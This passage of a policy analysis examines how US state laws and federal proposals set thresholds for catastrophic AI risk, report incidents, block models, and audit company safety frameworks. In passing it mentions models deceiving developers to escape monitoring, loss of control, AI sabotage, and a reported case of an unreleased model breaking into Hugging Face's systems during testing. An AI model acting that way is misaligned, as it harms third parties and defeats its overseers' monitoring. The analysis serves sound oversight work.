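After an attack, casualties can be counted rather than forecast, but the count may take weeks. For many incidents, the total doesn't affect whether they must be reported. Under California's act, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model is reportable if it results in any death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable without any injury, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The threshold of 50 matters mainly for the remaining kind of incident, harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk." For example, a criminal might use a model's advice to release a toxic gas, without anyone having stolen the model or lost control of it.

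The count may not matter even here if that phrase is read literally. A narrower reading requires the harm itself to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the developer then needs a rule for unfinished counts.

Suppose three days after such an attack, 44 people are known to be dead or seriously injured. Another 20 are in the hospital, and doctors think each has a 30% chance of turning out to be seriously injured. The expected total is 50. The total will exceed 50 if at least seven of the 20 are seriously injured, and the chance of that is 39% if the patients' outcomes are independent.

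California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so the developer would have to decide whether to report with the information it has on the third day. It might argue that it has not discovered a reportable incident until doctors confirm the 51st casualty. That reading would reward developers for counting slowly, and it conflicts with the legislature's finding that timely reports are essential.

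Two proposals address this problem directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would start a 72-hour clock when the developer learns facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, recommends similar wording with a 15-day deadline. A reasonable belief can usually rest on a probability below 50%, so a 39% chance could be enough. The count also matters less under the bill because, as the LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of its four kinds of incident require no harm at all.

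More time does not always resolve the doubt. Suppose that 72 hours after a cyberattack, the 90% interval for property damage is $200 million to $3 billion, and by the 15th day it has narrowed to $600 million to $1.6 billion. If both estimates are lognormal, the chance that the loss is above $1 billion has risen from 38% to 47%. The estimate is much more precise, but its center is now so close to the $1 billion threshold that it is less clear whether the loss exceeds it. The act also gives no method for valuing lost data and, unlike accounting standards, no rule for choosing one figure from a range.

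The developer should usually report early. California lets it amend the report later and exempts the report from the state's public records law, although officials may pass it to other agencies. If an unnecessary report costs $20,000 in staff time and a missed one risks a $1 million penalty, then under the cost-of-error formula the developer should report when the chance that a report is required exceeds about 2%. The same reasoning could lead developers to send the state many trivial reports, which the formula doesn't account for.

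A separate deadline applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, even to just one person. In all three states, the developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### Federal proposals to block dangerous models

The state acts don't let officials stop a model's release. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Several federal proposals would go further, and most of them would let the government block a model.

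Anthropic's framework of June 2026 uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but a different test for intervention. An agency could act if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards in place. The framework does not specify what probability counts as significant. It lists several ways to limit the agency's power, including requiring it to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself, and barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

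In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill from the company. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators who found a risk above the line would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. TechSpot mentions no standard of proof. Federal courts normally use a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases, which means more likely than not, but the outcome would also depend on what had to be proved. A judge might block D if the department had to prove only that the model *could* hurt more than 50 people, but could hardly block anything if it had to prove that the model *would* do so.

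The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has the most detailed procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary issues a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
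2. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. After a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on new findings.
4. A federal court can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence." In federal contracting rules, the phrase has meant enough information to support a reasonable belief. Those rules have required adequate evidence to suspend a contractor temporarily, but a preponderance of the evidence to debar one for longer. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could restrict a model on less than a 50% probability.

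Two other provisions would affect estimates that straddle the threshold. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them, so a published decision rule would become part of the procedure. Licensed private verifiers would also judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate by asking whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. This test resembles the mean rule. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. An earlier version of the bill left more to the courts. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the proposal, describes attorneys general asking a judge to block a product that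 a verifier had found too dangerous.

Another House bill from July, sponsored by Ted Lieu, sets the lowest standard. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems "deemed capable of causing" catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If "capable" means only that the harm is possible, all four scenarios would qualify. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would limit this power to certain emergencies.

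In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, which would place more of the burden on the companies (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). In a letter, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

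Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December, but it had stronger ones to consider. On November 19 three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the draft that followed with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. The original FRONTIER Act has been with House committees since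 July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would have overridden the three state acts on these subjects, but none of the newer bills would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What would justify blocking | Who decides | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite safeguards | an agency or a court | none stated |
| Anthropic's draft bill | potential harm above the line | a federal judge | none reported |
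| FRONTIER Act (July) | "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, with court review | "adequate evidence" at the hearing |
| Lieu's bill | system "deemed capable of causing" catastrophic harm | Homeland Security | none reported |
| Senate negotiators' plan | model judged unsafe | the government, with court review | no text published by mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act | "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | none in the announcement |
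| MONITOR Act | lack of approval | a new regulator in the Commerce Department | none reported |

### Whether blocking should require stronger proof than assessing

The main reason for a stricter rule is that a mistaken order costs much more than covering a risk unnecessarily in a safety framework. In the earlier example, covering a risk costs $2 million and prevents $38 million of harm, so the bar is 5%. Suppose that blocking the model would cost its users and developer $200 million and prevent $380 million of harm. The bar for blocking would then be about 34%. With these figures, A, B and C would all belong in the framework, but only C would justify an order.

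A blocking power is also easier to abuse. Officials could use a vague estimate to punish a company they disliked or help its competitor, and requiring them to prove the danger to a judge makes this harder. A blocking order can also keep a useful model from hospitals and security teams, and these losses are less visible than the casualties of an attack.

One argument against a stricter rule is that the largest catastrophes are often the least certain. If the attack in the example would do 25 times as much harm, the probability needed to block a release falls to about 2%, and even D would justify an order. The effects of delay may also be impossible to reverse once people have downloaded the model. And because the developer holds most of the evidence before a release, requiring the government to prove a high probability rewards developers for leaving dangerous capabilities unstudied. MONITOR's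 approval requirement would avoid this by making the developer apply before release.

The length of an order matters too. If blocking a model costs $200 million a year, a 45-day order costs about $25 million. When officials expect the attack within those 45 days, the order could still prevent the full $380 million of harm, so the probability needed to justify it is only about 6%. This supports the FRONTIER Act's approach of allowing a short order on preliminary evidence and requiring a written finding for a longer one, but not a long series of renewals on the same thin evidence.

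Congress could also raise the standard of proof without raising the probability that counts as dangerous. For example, a statute could let a judge block a model if the chance of more than 50 casualties is above 10%, but require clear and convincing evidence that the chance is that high. The government would then need strong evidence of a moderate risk, which is easier to obtain than evidence that a catastrophe will probably happen.

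The July FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk for developers' duty to assess risks and the Secretary's power to block models. The only difference is that a risk must be imminent before the Secretary can act. Sharing a definition could weaken the duty to assess. A judge reluctant to let officials shut down a model over a 5% risk might hold that 5% is not "material," and developers could then argue that they need not assess such risks either. Separate probability thresholds for assessing and blocking would prevent this.

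## Which risks a safety framework must address under each rule

Depending on its decision rule, a developer with the same four estimates might have to address all, some or none of the risks. The last two columns of the table show how much of the expected catastrophic harm would come from attacks the developer left out, assuming each attack happens once. The first of these columns measures harm in incidents above 50 casualties, and the second measures it in casualties from those incidents.

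| Rule | Scenarios covered | Share of incidents missed | Share of casualties missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile above 50 (95% confidence of exceeding the line) | none | 100% | 100% |
| Median above 50 | C | 42% | 80% |
| Exceedance probability above 20% | B, C | 17% | 61% |
| Mean above 50 | B, C, D | 14% | 3% |
| 95th percentile above 50 | A, B, C | 2% | 58% |
| Exceedance probability above 1% | all four | 0% | 0% |

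A precautionary default also covers all four, but it applies only if the analyst can't defend any probabilities.

The 95th-percentile rule misses few incidents but more than half of the expected casualties, because it leaves out risk D, which accounts for 300 of the roughly 517. The mean rule misses more incidents but hardly any of the expected casualties. Because the casualty totals depend so heavily on D, the rules could rank differently on a real list of risks.

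The mean rule covers D but not A, and no rule that sets a fixed minimum probability of exceeding the legal threshold can produce the same list. D has a 3% chance of exceeding the threshold and A has a 17% chance, so any minimum low enough to cover D also covers A.

### The kind of risk each rule leaves out

The median rule leaves out any attack that will probably hurt 50 people or fewer, however bad the less likely outcomes are. The 95th-percentile rule covers many of those attacks but leaves out the ones that nearly always fail, such as an ambitious plot by people with little skill. The mean rule covers rare disasters if they are large enough, but it leaves out mid-sized attacks with fairly narrow estimates, such as A. A 20% bar leaves out both attacks that nearly always fail and mid-sized attacks like A.

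With a 1% bar, the developer leaves out only remote possibilities, but it has to cover many minor risks, such as an attack with a 2% chance of hurting 60 people. The rule that demands 95% confidence leaves out serious risks. An attack with A's spread would need a median above 250 casualties to qualify, and one with B's spread would need a median above 1,000.

A developer can fill the gap in the 95th-percentile rule without adopting a very low bar by covering any risk whose 95th percentile or mean is above 50. This covers all four scenarios but leaves out the 2% chance of 60 casualties, which has a mean of 1.2. The developer then has to estimate the worst outcomes, but a rough figure is often enough. For example, D's mean is above 50 if a successful attack would hurt about 1,700 people or more.

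### Changing the rule compared with moving the line

California's reduction of its casualty threshold from 100 to 50 raises the probability that scenario A exceeds the threshold from 5% to 17%. How this changes the list of covered risks depends on the rule.

| Rule | Covered with a line of 100 | Covered with a line of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | none | C |
| 20% bar | C | B, C |
| Mean | B, C, D | B, C, D |
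| 95th percentile | B, C | A, B, C |
| 1% bar | all four | all four |

Halving the threshold adds at most one scenario under any of these rules. Keeping the threshold at 50 but replacing the median rule with the 95th-percentile rule adds two. For an attack with A's spread, the 95th percentile is five times the median, so switching rules has the same effect as keeping the median rule and lowering the threshold from 50 to 10. With B's spread, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 2.5. The choice of rule, which the legislatures left open, can therefore matter more than their change to the threshold.

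D has a 3% chance of exceeding any threshold below 10,000 casualties, so moving the threshold within that range makes no difference, and only a change of rule can bring D into the framework.

### What coverage changes in practice

Suppose scenario A is a release of toxic gas by a novice who relied on a model's advice. Under the 95th-percentile rule, the developer covers the attack. The text of California's act in AGORA then affects its work on a new model at five points:

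1. The developer sets a capability threshold for this kind of help. The threshold might be correcting a novice's mistakes as reliably as a trained chemist would. The act allows several tiers.
2. It tests whether the model reaches the threshold, and its framework describes how it uses outsiders in the assessment.
3. It applies mitigations based on the results, such as a filter that blocks detailed questions about toxic gases.
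4. It reviews the test results and the adequacy of the mitigations before deciding to release the model or use it extensively in-house.
5. It publishes a summary of the assessment, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, no later than the release.

Under the median rule, the developer would not treat A as a catastrophic risk and could skip all five steps for this attack.

The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because safeguards usually apply to a capability rather than a single attack. If scenario C is also a gas attack, the developer needs the filter for C even under the median rule, and the filter also reduces the risk from A. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, places a model in its second tier for chemical and biological risks if the model can help novices create known threats, whatever the casualty estimate for a particular attack.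 The choice of rule matters most when no similar attack is covered. If A were the only gas attack on the list, omitting it could leave the developer without a threshold, test or filter for toxic gases.

Severity also affects which capabilities a developer tests first. OpenAI builds its safeguards in this area mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe.

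Covering a risk does not guarantee strong safeguards. The act requires a developer to describe its approach to mitigation, but a developer could cover A and conclude that a modest filter is enough. It would still have to publish a summary of the assessment, which outsiders could criticize.

### Harm levels in company frameworks

Major developers often set their own thresholds for serious harm far above the statutory one. OpenAI's governance framework uses the statutory figures but omits serious injuries. Its Preparedness Framework, which guides the company's own decisions, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains there that it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

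If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that casualty level is 40 times the statutory level of 50. A developer that used a line of 2,000 and a 1% bar would cover only D, because the chance of exceeding that line is about 0.6% for B and far lower for A and C. By contrast, the 95th-percentile rule with a line of 50 covers every scenario except D. A developer therefore needs a separate classification for the law, even if its voluntary policy is strict about the largest disasters.

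OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer considered the framework suited to the systems it was building.

Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The policy's capability thresholds do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The voluntary policy alone therefore gives an incomplete picture of the risks Anthropic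 assesses.

*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, describes Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks. Meta considers how much a model contributes to a catastrophic scenario. It does not release a model that gives significant help, and it stops developing one that could uniquely enable the whole scenario. xAI has a numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks, but it concerns the model's answers.

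| Company and document | Level that triggers action | Relation to the statutory line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage | same figures, without serious injuries |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | at least 40 times as many people |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | the most severe harms, such as existential threats | far higher, with no general figure |
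| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), cyberattacks | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | no figure for "severe" in the threshold |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | a model's contribution to a catastrophic scenario | tiers based on contribution, not a casualty count |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (2025), biological and chemical risks | a numerical threshold for the model's answers | measures the model's behavior, not harm |

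OpenAI's governance framework and Anthropic's voluntary policy contain no rule for an estimate that falls on both sides of the threshold. OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" and adds "appropriate safety margins," but gives no number for either. Anthropic's description of its compliance framework mentions tiers for evaluating capabilities but no method for comparing a range of casualties with 50. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a decision rule, because "expected harm" normally refers to a mean, but to apply it the company would also need a figure to compare the mean with.

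Vague limits are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Limits on capabilities are more common than limits on harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of them.

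### How a developer could game a rule

A developer can shorten its list by splitting one scenario into several. Suppose its limit is two incidents with more than 50 casualties every 10,000 years, the same frequency as the British limit for major industrial sites. If attacks like B happen once every 1,000 years, about 3.1 per 10,000 years would exceed 50 casualties, so the developer has to cover B. But if it divides B into attacks in the first half of the year and attacks in the second half, each half would produce only about 1.5 such incidents per 10,000 years. The developer could then leave out both, although the danger is unchanged.

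The remedy is to apply the limit to the total for all attacks that depend on the same capability, because dividing B doesn't change that total. Anterola and colleagues' model avoids the problem in the same way, by adding up expected harm across all the ways an attack could happen.

A developer can get around a rule that ignores frequency by merging scenarios. Suppose a developer combines C with four equally common attacks that never hurt more than 50 people. The exceedance probability is 14% for the combined scenario, compared with 71% for C alone, so with a 20% bar the developer could leave out the whole group. To prevent this, the framework should require a separate estimate for each type of attack the analyst can identify in advance, and should cover the group if any member is above the bar.

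The developer could also choose a percentile after seeing the estimate. A's 95th percentile is 100 casualties, but its 80th is about 46, so a developer that wanted to leave A out could say it uses the 80th percentile. That may sound cautious to people who don't know that the developer chose the percentile after seeing the estimate.

To rule this out, the developer should publish one percentile for all risks before it receives any estimates. If it later changes the percentile, it should apply the old one to assessments already in progress and publish which risks are covered under each percentile. California's requirement to justify material changes within 30 days helps less, because the developer can publish its justification after making the change. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate update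 from a weaker commitment. OpenAI has promised a public changelog with justifications for material updates to its governance framework.

Even an honest developer can leave too much out of its safety framework if many risks fall just below the probability cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5% and the developer faces 20 kinds of attack, each with a 4% chance of causing enough harm to exceed the legal threshold. If each attack happens once and the outcomes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one exceeds the threshold, yet the framework covers none of them.

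A limit on the total probability of the excluded risks would fix this. If the limit were 20%, the developer could leave out at most five of these attacks and would have to cover the other 15. It could start with the ones cheapest to mitigate. This limit is compatible with the single-incident requirement in the state laws because the developer adds up each incident's probability of exceeding the line, not the incidents' casualties. Anthropic's policy already requires an overall assessment of risk as well as one for each threat, but sets no numerical limit on the total.

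### A low bar for assessment and a higher one for costly safeguards

A developer that uses one severity threshold to decide both which risks to assess carefully and which justify expensive safeguards has to compromise between the two purposes. It can avoid this by setting a low threshold for assessment and a higher one for expensive safeguards. California's act permits tiered capability thresholds and doesn't prohibit tiers based on severity as well.

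Suppose a set of safeguards costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of harm from an attack above the line. The cost-of-error formula then gives a bar of 25% for the safeguards. A thorough assessment costs $300,000. If it always revealed whether the attack would exceed the line, it would be worth doing whenever the probability of exceeding it was above 1% ($300,000 ÷ $30 million). Real assessments are less conclusive, so the bar for doing one should be somewhat higher. For example, it would be 2% if the assessment revealed only half of the dangerous attacks.

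With either bar for assessment, the developer would assess all four scenarios. It would apply the costly safeguards to B and C immediately and wait for more evidence on A and D.

For A, we can use the earlier example of a study with an 80% chance of lowering the exceedance probability from 17% to 2% and a 20% chance of raising it to 77%. Without the study, the developer would not apply the safeguards, and the expected harm would be $5.1 million (17% of $30 million). With the study, the expected cost of a wrong decision would be about $900,000:

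- If the probability falls to 2%, the developer still does without the safeguards, at an expected cost of $600,000.
- If it rises to 77%, the developer applies them, at an expected cost of $2.3 million (a 23% chance of wasting $10 million).

The study therefore saves about $4.2 million and costs only $300,000. A developer with a single 25% bar would never have commissioned it.

The second bar should also depend on how large the harm could be. Under a fixed 25% bar, the developer would never apply the costly safeguards to D, even though a successful attack would hurt 10,000 people. If the developer applies them whenever the probability is above 25% or mean casualties are above 50, it also protects against D.

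Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin. OpenAI requires it whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model undergoes reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its actions. Few developers would accept that cost for every risk with a 1% chance of exceeding the legal threshold.

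In the same case, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that doubts its own estimate should therefore apply the costly safeguards until the assessment is finished, at least where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

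Several companies already use such steps for capabilities. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make the case that their models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. The argument can be fairly simple while the risk is "merely plausible," but needs more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. OpenAI likewise imposed some controls when it suspected Astra's cyber abilities and required stronger ones once they were confirmed. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor's guide to these policies, reports that Google DeepMind has added "Tracked Capability Levels" to give earlier warning than its main thresholds.

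Under the state laws, a developer with two steps should treat a risk as covered once it reaches the first step. If the developer waited until the second step to call risk A catastrophic, it could leave the assessment of A out of its published summaries. Before the second step, it should keep A in the framework with cheaper mitigations, such as a simple filter, and explain why the expensive ones do not yet apply.

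### What to record for an auditor

An auditor can check a classification only if the developer has kept a record of the rule, estimate and calculation behind it. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A casualty estimate is at least as hard to check if the developer publishes only the conclusion.

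METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain template for developers, divides the work into identifying risks, analyzing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. A decision record can follow the same order. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its governance framework, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold, and a decision record can usefully include both.

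The record below is for scenario A under a 5% bar, which is equivalent to the 95th-percentile rule. Its dates and supporting details are invented.

| Entry | Record for scenario A |
|---|---|
| Rule | Cover the risk if the chance of more than 50 casualties is above 5% |
| Date of the rule | Published January 15, 2027, before the estimate |
| Scenario | One release of a toxic gas by a novice using the model's advice; every serious attempt counts as an incident |
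| Legal conduct | Expert-level help with a chemical weapon |
| Inputs | 2,000 people in the area, 10% exposed, 10% of those seriously harmed; each factor's 95th percentile is about 2.5 times its median; factors independent |
| Source of inputs | Three outside experts; original answers and simulation code on file |
| Severity estimate | Lognormal; median 20 casualties; 90% interval 4 to 100 |
| Spread | ln(100 ÷ 20) ÷ 1.645 = 0.978 |
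| Exceedance probability | ln(50 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.978 = 0.937; 1 − Φ(0.937) = 17% |
| Property damage | Too small to affect the result |
| Decision | Covered, because 17% is above 5% |
| Sensitivity | 27% if the interval is 1.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale; left out if the top of the interval falls to 50 or below |
| Action | Test for chemical assistance before release; filter dangerous questions; publish a summary |
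| Approval and review | Head of safety, March 1, 2027; review by September 1, 2027, or on new evidence about the gas's toxicity |

An auditor who enters the median and the top of the interval into the two formulas should get 17%. The auditor can also use the simulation code to check the interval itself, and the dates to check whether the rule came before the estimate. The developer should keep the same record for each risk it excludes, along with the total probability of all the excluded risks. Otherwise the auditor would see only the decisions to include risks.

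Repeating the calculation doesn't show that the rule is strict enough. If the developer had adopted the median rule, an auditor could confirm that the developer correctly left A out. Anthropic's policy similarly limits its roughly annual outside review to whether the company followed its main procedures. Illinois's auditors will judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the act. Levi and colleagues note that these auditors must also explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditors could use those recommendations to object to a lax rule.

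The public version of the record may have to omit details that could help an attacker, such as the name of the gas. California allows such redactions if the developer describes and justifies them and keeps the unredacted information for five years. In Illinois, the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The developer should keep the full decision record for at least as long, because an auditor who questions an old classification will need the original inputs to redo it.
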